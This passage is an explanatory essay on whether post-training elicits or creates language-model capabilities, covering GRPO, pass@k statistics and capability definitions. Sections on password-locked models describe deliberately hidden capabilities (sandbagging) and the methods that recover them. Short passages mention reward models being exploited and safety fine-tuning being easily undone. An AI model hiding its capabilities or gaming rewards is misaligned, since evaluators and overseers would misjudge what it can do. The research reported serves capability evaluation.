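# When a model has learned something new and when it has reused existing skills

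## What training changes, and what "new" can mean

Developers train a large language model in stages. The first and by far the longest, pretraining, makes the model good at continuing text. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant, a programmer or a solver of mathematics problems. The resulting model often does things that the base model (the model before a given stage) did not do, and researchers disagree about why. Some think post-training mostly elicits abilities, meaning that it makes abilities the base model already had show up reliably. Others think it can create abilities the base model lacked. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, because "the model learned something new" can mean at least four things.

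### How training moves probabilities

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

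$$p(y|x) = p(y_1|x)\; p(y_2|x,y_1)\; p(y_3|x,y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. An answer of a thousand tokens at 0.99 each has probability of about 0.00004. Any particular long solution to a mathematics problem is therefore unlikely, and the quantity to track is the total probability of all the texts that end in the right result. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, that total is 0.2.

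The total probability is never exactly zero, because the function that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Strictly speaking, any model can therefore produce any text that fits within its length limit.

Training shifts these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. Pretraining goes through a very large body of text and, at each position, raises the probability of the token that came next. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount of text for OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, as about 3.9 trillion tokens.

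Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller set of chosen prompts and good answers. It makes the example answers more probable and other answers to similar prompts less probable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues against dismissing SFT as mere imitation, as people often do, because its effect depends on where the examples come from. They may come from a person, a stronger model or a search program, and a rich enough source can supply answers that the model would never have sampled by itself.

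In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers instead of copying supplied ones, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, lists typical checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. The older technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers with a second model trained on people's preferences. That suits tasks no program can check, but the model in training may find answers that the second model wrongly scores highly.

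### One step of GRPO

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the standard algorithm for RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and one step of it is simple enough to do by hand.

Take a question and sample a group of answers from the current model. DeepSeek used 64 per question in that first paper and 16 for the better-known model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Score each answer, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then compute each answer's advantage, which is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

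$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is nearly 4, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all 16 are right, as *NGRPO* (2025) notes.

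That zero is a major reason people doubt that RLVR creates anything. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of answering a question correctly, a group of 16 answers will include a correct one about 1.6% of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, training will in practice never produce one. But the model can improve on a question without first answering it correctly. DeepSeek's run took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through its questions only 1.6 times, so most of them came up once or twice. Any progress on the hardest questions presumably came from successes on others, since the model uses the same weights for all questions.

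GRPO also has two brakes. It clips the size of each change, and it charges a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Li and Liu make much of the penalty. If the reference is the base model $p_0$, the reward is $R$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, then the best possible outcome of training is

$$q^*(y|x) \propto p_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the base model gives a right answer with probability 1 in 1,000 and a tempting wrong one with probability 1 in 2, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The right answer's factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so its odds relative to the wrong answer go from 500 to 1 against to 44 to 1 in favour. A benchmark score would rise sharply, even though training has only reweighted answers that the base model already gave. Li and Liu show that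 SFT fits the same formula, with the examples acting as the reward, as long as the base model gives those examples a non-negligible probability.

The formula assumes a fixed reference, so it may not describe actual runs well. DeepSeek set the penalty low and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so by the end nothing tied the model directly to its starting point.

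### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a model has learned something new may mean any of the following:

1. Nobody had seen the model do it before.
2. The base model could not have produced it within a fair budget of attempts.
3. Training had to supply a lot of information to bring it about.
4. A different mechanism inside the model now does the work.

An invented model shows how these come apart. It can reverse a string, turning *cat* into *tac*, and it can move each letter one place along the alphabet, turning *cat* into *dbu*. When a user asks for both in order, it does one and stops. After some RLVR it answers *ubd* nearly every time. (With these two operations the result is the same whichever comes first. What the model has to get right is applying the second to the output of the first.)

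The first claim is true here, but it depends as much on the observers as on the model, because a more patient tester might have seen *ubd* last week.

Suppose that tester finds that the base model got the double operation right once in 200 tries. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand. So the second claim can't be judged until someone specifies the number of tries. Li and Liu base their definitions on this point. Since a model gives every text some probability, they ask which behaviours it can produce in practice, given limits on sampling and search, and call that set its accessible support. They call post-training elicitation when it makes behaviours inside the set more reliable, and creation when it enlarges the set. They acknowledge that the set depends on the sampling method,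 the checker and the amount of computation.

Suppose instead that the base model's habit of stopping after one operation is so strong that a million samples contain no success. A developer then adds a sentence to the prompt, telling the model to write out the reversed string first and then shift its letters, and the model succeeds every time. The behaviour was out of reach under the original prompt, but one sentence was enough to bring it out. Conversely, a model can sometimes give the right answer while lacking the information to do so reliably. Suppose the fixed shift is replaced with a secret table that gives each of the 26 letters its own arbitrary shift. For any single letter, the base model can guess right about one time in 26, which is well within reach. To be right every time, it needs the whole table, which is roughly 120 bits. The model has no way of working these out, so training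 has to supply them.

The fourth claim is about what happens inside the model. After training, the model might write *tac* and then apply its old letter-shifting mechanism, or it might have developed a single pathway that reads the letters from the back and shifts them as it goes. Either way, it prints *ubd*. One person could say the model could always do the task, because of the one success in 200, and another could say training built something, because of the new pathway, and both could be right about the same model.

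### New to the model and new to the world

All four claims compare a model with its own earlier state, regardless of whether anyone else had already done the same thing. A model that learns to reverse a string and shift its letters has learned something new in this sense, even though any programmer can do it.

In May 2026, however, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reported. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a suitably scaled square grid, in which the number of such pairs grows barely faster than $n$, is close to the best arrangement. The model constructed arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

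The disproof was new to mathematics, but it was built mostly from known ideas. Nine mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which traces the main ingredients to earlier work. Erdős's grid amounts to a set of points in one particular number system, the Gaussian integers. Will Sawin explains in the paper that the obvious generalisation, taking larger and larger chunks of a richer number system, only gives Erdős's old bound again. The model instead kept the chunk at a fixed size and moved through an endless sequence of richer and richer systems. Number theorists had known for decades how to build such sequences, but using them on this problem was new.

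Even people close to the proof disagree about how inventive it was. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring inventiveness by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. He guesses that the list for this one would be fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample". His measure is similar to the third claim above, but uses a human expert instead of the base model.

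To tell whether post-training taught the model the skills behind the disproof, one would need to know whether the base model could already handle the number theory and whether it would ever have tried to refute a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. It also reports how success varies with the amount of computation spent on answering. Neither fact is a comparison of the model before and after post-training. Reinforcement learning may have built the decisive skills, or pretraining may have supplied them all and the model put them together with unusual persistence.

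### Where the dispute came from

The modern argument starts with *LIMA* (2023), which proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It says that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The evidence was a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that the supporting tests mostly measured chat, where style matters a lot. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities".

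Reinforcement learning at first seemed to fit the hypothesis. *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO improved majority-vote accuracy over many samples but did not improve pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ samples is right. Training had apparently made correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve. DeepSeek suspected that this was partly due to its own choices to train only on questions already used for SFT and to use a basic sampling method.

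Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, came next, with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to a base model. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its answers grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team skipped SFT because it hoped unrestricted training would better bring out "novel reasoning capabilities". We can't tell from the score alone whether it did, because reweighting can produce jumps of that size under the formula above. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the two camps that have since formed. One stresses that a model which never samples a correct solution never gets a reward to learn from. The other, which the paper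 supports, points to experiments where pass@k rises substantially after training.

For safety, the difference is partly in how much work it takes to obtain a dangerous ability. If a base model has a latent ability to break into computer systems, anyone who can fine-tune it may be able to bring that ability out with a small set of examples or a short training run. If the ability has to be created, someone must first supply what the model lacks, such as expert data, a search procedure, tools or more pretraining. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to which case applies. Mao and colleagues took two saved states of an OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems and gave them the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards. The best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

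## Having a capability that has not been shown

The OLMo state that reached 55% may already have been able to do that arithmetic before the extra training without showing it, or it may have lacked the ability and only been easier to teach. Distinguishing these cases requires an account of capability that doesn't equate having one with displaying it.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Firestone's definition of competence, which includes "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given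 capacity".

According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a language model may fail to show a competence it has because the test makes extra demands, the model has too little room to compute, or other processes inside it interfere. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the first. A base model asked about someone's mistaken belief may be unable to answer in the format the test requires, but the probabilities it gives to the possible answers may still show the competence.

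Not everyone accepts the analogy. People find sentences harder with each clause nested inside another ("the rat the cat the dog chased bit died"), and linguists usually blame working memory. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, and so no reason to credit them with an underlying competence beyond what their performance shows. This argument is reasonable for nested clauses but weaker when a model can write out its working, because extra tokens then help it much as extra time and paper help a person.

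Philosophers make a related distinction between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve here and now. For a language model, the equivalents of the racket and court include the prompt, the sampling settings and the length allowed for its answer. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call these background conditions. They imagine a chatbot with a filter that blocks every harmful answer. The chatbot can't deliver such an answer, but the model inside it still has the general ability to write one.

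### Why chance and display both fail as tests

Every model gives every text some probability, so having some chance of producing the right text is too weak a test for a latent capability. By that test, a network with random weights can already prove any theorem whose proof fits within its length limit. Every change made by post-training would count as elicitation rather than creation, even one that installs the secret table of 26 letter shifts.

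A model does not have a capability just because it could produce the right output by chance. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a given 1,000-token proof with a probability of about $10^{-4699}$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anthony Kenny made the same point about people when he argued that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime does not have the ability to hit it.

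A model can have capabilities it has not shown. If it had only the capabilities it displays, every improvement after training would be a new capability rather than a latent one brought out. A model would also gain the ability to do long sums when a user adds "work step by step" to the prompt, and lose it when the next user leaves the phrase out. A model that nobody had tested would have no capabilities.

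A natural compromise is to say that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use roughly this definition, but they reject it because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a prompt instructs a model to answer every question with 57 and then asks for 23 + 34, the model can answer correctly without adding the numbers. They therefore also require that the model be trying to do the task.

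### What trying could mean

In philosophy, the plain form of the conditional analysis holds that a person has an ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. One standard objection is that a good golfer can try an easy putt and miss, yet surely had the ability to sink it. Another, from Keith Lehrer, is that a man might take a red sweet if he chose to, but have such a horror of them that he can't choose one and so is unable to touch them.

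Harding and Sharadin handle the golfer example by requiring reliability. They say a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably correct across instances of the task when it tries. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which requires no will or intention.

One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input and see whether the output changes. The output should change if the edit matters to the task, and stay the same if it doesn't. A model that is trying to add should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". A model instructed to say 57 fails the first part of the test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to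 say 57, but it will probably fail the second part because its answer is likely to change when the question is reworded.

Harding and Sharadin admit that the test is rough. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves nothing to hold constant. They expect that some cases will require examining the model's internal computation.

Base models pose a more practical difficulty, because they often don't attempt the task. Given a mathematics problem, a base model may write five more problems, as in a textbook. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards such outputs and scores the rest. If 990 of 1,000 outputs are discarded and 9 of the remaining 10 are right, the model scores 90%, but the evidence is very weak, particularly if the model attempts only the easier questions. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing strong conclusions in such cases.

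The hardest case is a model that never tries, which is Lehrer's problem again. Harding and Sharadin believe that reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly leaves harmful capabilities in place and makes models less likely to attempt harmful tasks, partly because a little further fine-tuning undoes its effect. But if such training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt at hate speech, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, even though the conditional, that it would succeed if it tried, might still be true. They propose requiring that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success, where availability depends on how probable the action is. This brings probability back into the definition, and someone still has to decide how probable is enough. Accessible support addresses that by stating a budget.

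Separating trying from succeeding is still useful. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in a prompt mainly gets a model to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes its attempts more successful. Reinforcement learning could have either effect. Even if a model's attempts succeeded more often after training, that would not show that training had created a capability, because a better prompt might have improved the base model's attempts as much.

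### Lookup tables, hints and a thousand examples

UNIFORM's output changes whenever anyone rephrases or even just repeats the question, so the output isn't directed at proving anything.

A model that has stored the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and does no adding, is a harder case. It is perfectly reliable and passes both halves of the test for trying. Harding and Sharadin discuss a man, Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. His score is no evidence of that ability if he has memorised only the vases in the test, but they think it fair to say he can detect forgeries if he has memorised every Ming vase. By the same reasoning, the model can add two-digit numbers, though it has no general ability to add.

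*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes telling the two apart by testing on families of problems that can grow in size while requiring the same competence. Its experiments with ordering problems showed that a model's score can improve because it succeeds on a wider range of problems, even if it lacks competence across the whole family. Whether a capability is new depends on how broadly one describes it. If post-training extends the table to three digits by adding another 810,000 entries, it has created a capability for three-digit addition, but the model is no closer to adding in general.

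A hint may supply part of the capability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if the model shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. A reasonable prompt could ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, the instruction to reverse a string first and then shift its letters is reasonable, but a prompt that contains the secret table is not. "Look for a counterexample" is harder to classify, since it is short but may be the one idea the model lacked. Testing the same hint on many problems can help. A fixed sentence that helps with hundreds of problems can't contain all their answers, but a hint that an expert writes for one problem may contain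 most of its solution.

If a model succeeds at a task only after a thousand fine-tuning examples, Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, so its success does not settle what the base model could do. But they allow that success after fine-tuning that took very little computation compared with the original training is indirect evidence that the base model already had the capability.

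The number of examples isn't enough to tell whether the model learned something new, though. A thousand random five-letter strings with their shifted versions would show each letter of the secret table about 190 times, enough to teach the whole table. A thousand examples of reversing and shifting by one place contain as much text but may only teach the model to continue after the first operation. The relevant quantity is how much information the examples supply that the model lacked. Leaving some kinds of problem out of the examples also helps. If the model still solves them, either it already had the skill or it learned a rule that applies beyond the examples.

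### Capabilities that researchers hid

With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether it has a capability it hasn't shown. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide capabilities they were known to have. For programming, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to do the task well. They then trained a model to give answers of that quality when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate answers from a much weaker model based on Pythia-1B. They did much the same for competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

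Password-locked models show a limit of the test for trying. Without the password, a locked model answers as a weak model would. A weak but genuine attempt changes when the problem changes and may hold up when the problem is reworded, so the test can record that the locked model tried and failed. Only a prompt containing the password reveals the capability.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries so little information. One example can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered skill must have been there already. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the unlocked model did worse than it could with the password but still better than Llama-7B, so it did not copy the extra skill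 from the demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some models with a different password for each subject or type of problem. Fine-tuning on 512 examples from one area usually unlocked the others too, although these locks were weaker to begin with.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable. In one method, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse on mathematics, because the model, while imitating Pythia-1B, rarely produced a right answer to reinforce. When the locked model instead imitated random tokens, reinforcement learning made no progress. The capability was certainly present in both cases, so reinforcement learning's failure to bring out a capability is weak evidence that the base model lacked it.

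*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods that could be used to assess a model for dangerous skills: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations as it runs. The study used ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind made with a technique called circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that training the tougher kind makes both the model's internal representations and its words differ when the password is absent.

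| Task | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, both kinds of model | Prompting | Steering |
| Writing code, circuit-broken model | Fine-tuning | Prompting and steering |

Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining techniques helps, and they recommend that evaluators use fine-tuning whenever they can. An evaluator who had tried only prompts on the circuit-broken model would have wrongly concluded that it could not write the code.

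### A skill that came before the prompt worked

In the password experiments, researchers hid a capability on purpose. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found one that was hidden for a while unintentionally. They trained an image generator on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. The prompt was a set of numbers giving the size and colour.

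With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs started drawing small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on earlier saved states. They adjusted the model's internal activations in the direction of "blue" or "small", or they exaggerated the colour in the prompt by asking for something bluer than usual. Both methods produced small blue circles in every run from about 6,000 steps.

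Pushing the activations towards blue did not produce the right pictures before about 6,000 training steps, so the push alone can't account for the skill. Park and colleagues also transplanted the component that reads the prompt from a finished model into earlier states of the same model. With this component in place, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. This suggests that the remaining training mostly connected the prompt to a skill the model already had.

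A similar gap appeared with photographs of faces. A model that had not seen women in hats during training still failed to draw them from ordinary prompts after two million steps, although adjusting its activations could produce them from about step 500,000. These are small image models tested on simple combinations of attributes, so the timing may not carry over to language models. The results do show that a capability can exist before ordinary prompts bring it out.

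### Hidden on purpose and half formed

A password-locked model has a complete skill and a simple rule about when to use it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that natural capabilities may be hidden for more complicated reasons, and may be less "salient" because nobody first trained the model to be good at the task. To test whether adding the lock late mattered, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much. But even they had been trained on the full skill throughout, whenever the password was present.

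*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied knowledge that nobody had hidden. The researchers asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as whom a person married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was right. They measured knowledge by how often a right answer scored above a wrong one. By that measure, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the model's output probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

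Recognising an answer is easier than coming up with it, and Gekhman and colleagues had to supply the right answer in those cases before the classifier could rank it. So the models had a latent capability to recognise these facts, but it is less clear that they had a latent capability to state them. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms. A further 40% improvement was out of reach because the right answers never appeared in the samples.

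Pretraining may also leave a skill unfinished. For example, a model might add columns of digits correctly but lose the carried digit after the third column. No password would make it add eight-digit numbers, because no part of it can do so yet. Completing the skill might take a few dozen examples or many thousands. The experiments with locked models don't show which, because in all of them the skill was complete before anyone tried to recover it.

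## Whether the base model could already produce the answer

One way to look for a skill that a base model has not shown is to let it try the same problem many times. If it succeeds once in 500 tries before training and every time afterward, training has made an existing success more frequent, and calling the result a new capability requires further argument. The case for a new capability is stronger if the base model never succeeds in 10,000 tries, though how much stronger has to be calculated.

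### Counting successes over many tries

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, it fails $k$ times running with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, this comes to 1% for one try, 63% for 100 tries and over 99.9% for 1,000.

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ tries, averaged over its problems. Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores with more tries. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each try, both score 50% on one try. On ten tries, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 99.9%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses this to explain how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$. Training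 may push the success rate on some problems towards 100% and on others towards zero.

Nobody can observe $p$ directly. Researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ right ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of the $n$ answers includes a right one. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting $p = 1/4$ into the first formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, so a pass@k curve is noisy at its right-hand end, which is the part in dispute.

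A model that fails a problem $n$ times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it holds because at any higher rate the chance of $n$ straight failures would be below about 5%. For 128 tries the limit is about 2.3%, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats a model as lacking the capability to solve any problem on which its success rate is below that. This cut-off makes it easier to count a capability as new. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem would probably find no solution in 128 tries, but it would find at least one in 1,024 tries 87% of the time. If a training run sampled 16 answers to each of 10,000 such problems, it would have about 320 right answers to reinforce.

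### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison across many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of these models that other groups had trained by RLVR. They used six benchmarks, from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024), with up to 128 or 1,024 tries per problem.

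The trained models scored higher with one try per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. Results were similar on programming tests and on math problems with pictures.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on problems they had held back:

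| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the base model's reasoning ability limits the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems within the allowed number of attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Among about 50 consecutive programming problems, a trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed. In a test on only two problems, the base model also gave the tokens in the trained model's solutions high probabilities, similar to those in its own most typical answers.

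There is stronger evidence that RLVR did little to expand the range of problems the model could solve than that it narrowed that range. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and pass@256 on the held-out problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Three of the six finished slightly ahead. The clear loss came with longer training. Less varied output explains part of that loss, but the trained model still fell behind the base model when they raised its sampling temperature until its answers were as varied.

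Distillation, which is SFT on the written reasoning of a stronger model, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of tries. This fits Li and Liu's point that the effect of SFT depends on where the examples come from, since the distilled model's training examples contained solutions it did not have to find for itself.

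### An argument for a ceiling

The crossing curves seem to confirm an argument that many people find convincing even without them:

1. RLVR learns only from answers that the model samples.
2. Those answers come from the base model.
3. A problem with no right answer among its samples gives training nothing to reinforce.
4. Reinforcement makes a sampled answer more probable and does not add any new answer.

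It would follow that a trained model can solve only what the base model could already solve, however rarely.

RLVR learns only from sampled answers, and GRPO gets zero advantage from a group in which every answer is wrong. But it is less clear that reinforcement only changes how likely the base model's existing answers are, or that this would limit the trained model much. The penalty for moving away from the base model is a good place to check, because it should lower any limit on what the trained model can do.

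With the penalty, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(q/p_0)$ over answers drawn from $q$. It is zero when $q$ equals $p_0$ and positive otherwise. The reweighting formula from earlier gives the solution, $q^* = p_0\,e^{R/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

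$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $q$, and it can do no better than zero, which it reaches when $q = q^*$. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives a right answer with probability 0.000001 and a wrong one with probability 0.5, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The odds start at 500,000 to 1 against the right answer. It becomes more likely than the wrong one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.076, because $1/\beta$ then exceeds the natural logarithm of 500,000, about 13.1. The odds are still 23 to 1 against the right answer at $\beta = 0.1$, but about 970 to 1 in its favour at $\beta = 0.05$.

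Developers often set $\beta$ much lower than that. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run with $\beta = 0.0001$, which makes a right answer's factor $e^{10{,}000}$, or roughly $10^{4343}$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at $\beta = 0$ the base model drops out of the objective. Yue and colleagues used no penalty when they compared the six algorithms. The formula therefore doesn't limit how likely training can make a right answer unless the base model gives that answer a probability of exactly zero, which language models never do.

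The obstacle is finding the answer. The formula describes the best distribution if the reward of every possible text is known. An actual training run scores only a few samples, and may never draw an answer that rare.

### Why the ceiling can move

The argument's weak step is its assumption that the samples come from the base model, which is true only until the first update. Every later sample comes from the updated model, and because all problems share the same weights, learning from a success on one problem can change the chance of solving another.

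A model might solve some algebra problems 5% of the time and some longer ones once in a million tries, mostly because it loses track of minus signs. Training on the shorter problems makes it more careful with signs. Its success rate on the longer ones could then rise to one in 10,000, and after more training to one in 100. Groups of 16 tries then start to contain right answers, so reinforcement can act on the longer problems directly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defends a version of this account for problems that chain several steps together. At each stage, the model only needs to sample answers that are already within its reach, but it ends up solving problems that the base model would not have solved in any practical number of tries.

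Yue and colleagues doubt that RLVR takes a model far beyond what its base model could produce in practice, because the space of possible texts is so vast that most departures from the base model's habits produce nonsense and earn no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both sides. In its experiments on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points.

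They then tried a curriculum. They sampled 256 answers to every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They picked 20 problems from the hard end, half of them barely solvable and half just out of reach, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's written solutions. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. A small amount of outside help followed by reinforcement thus raised the limit, which reinforcement alone had not done. The gain is too broad for the model to have just memorised a few dozen solutions, though the teacher may have supplied the ideas that mattered.

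### Reach within a budget

Li and Liu use "accessible support" to mean the set of behaviours that a model can produce within given limits on sampling and search. The concept is their attempt to specify what a ceiling would apply to. They distinguish four situations by where the desired behaviour lies at the start.

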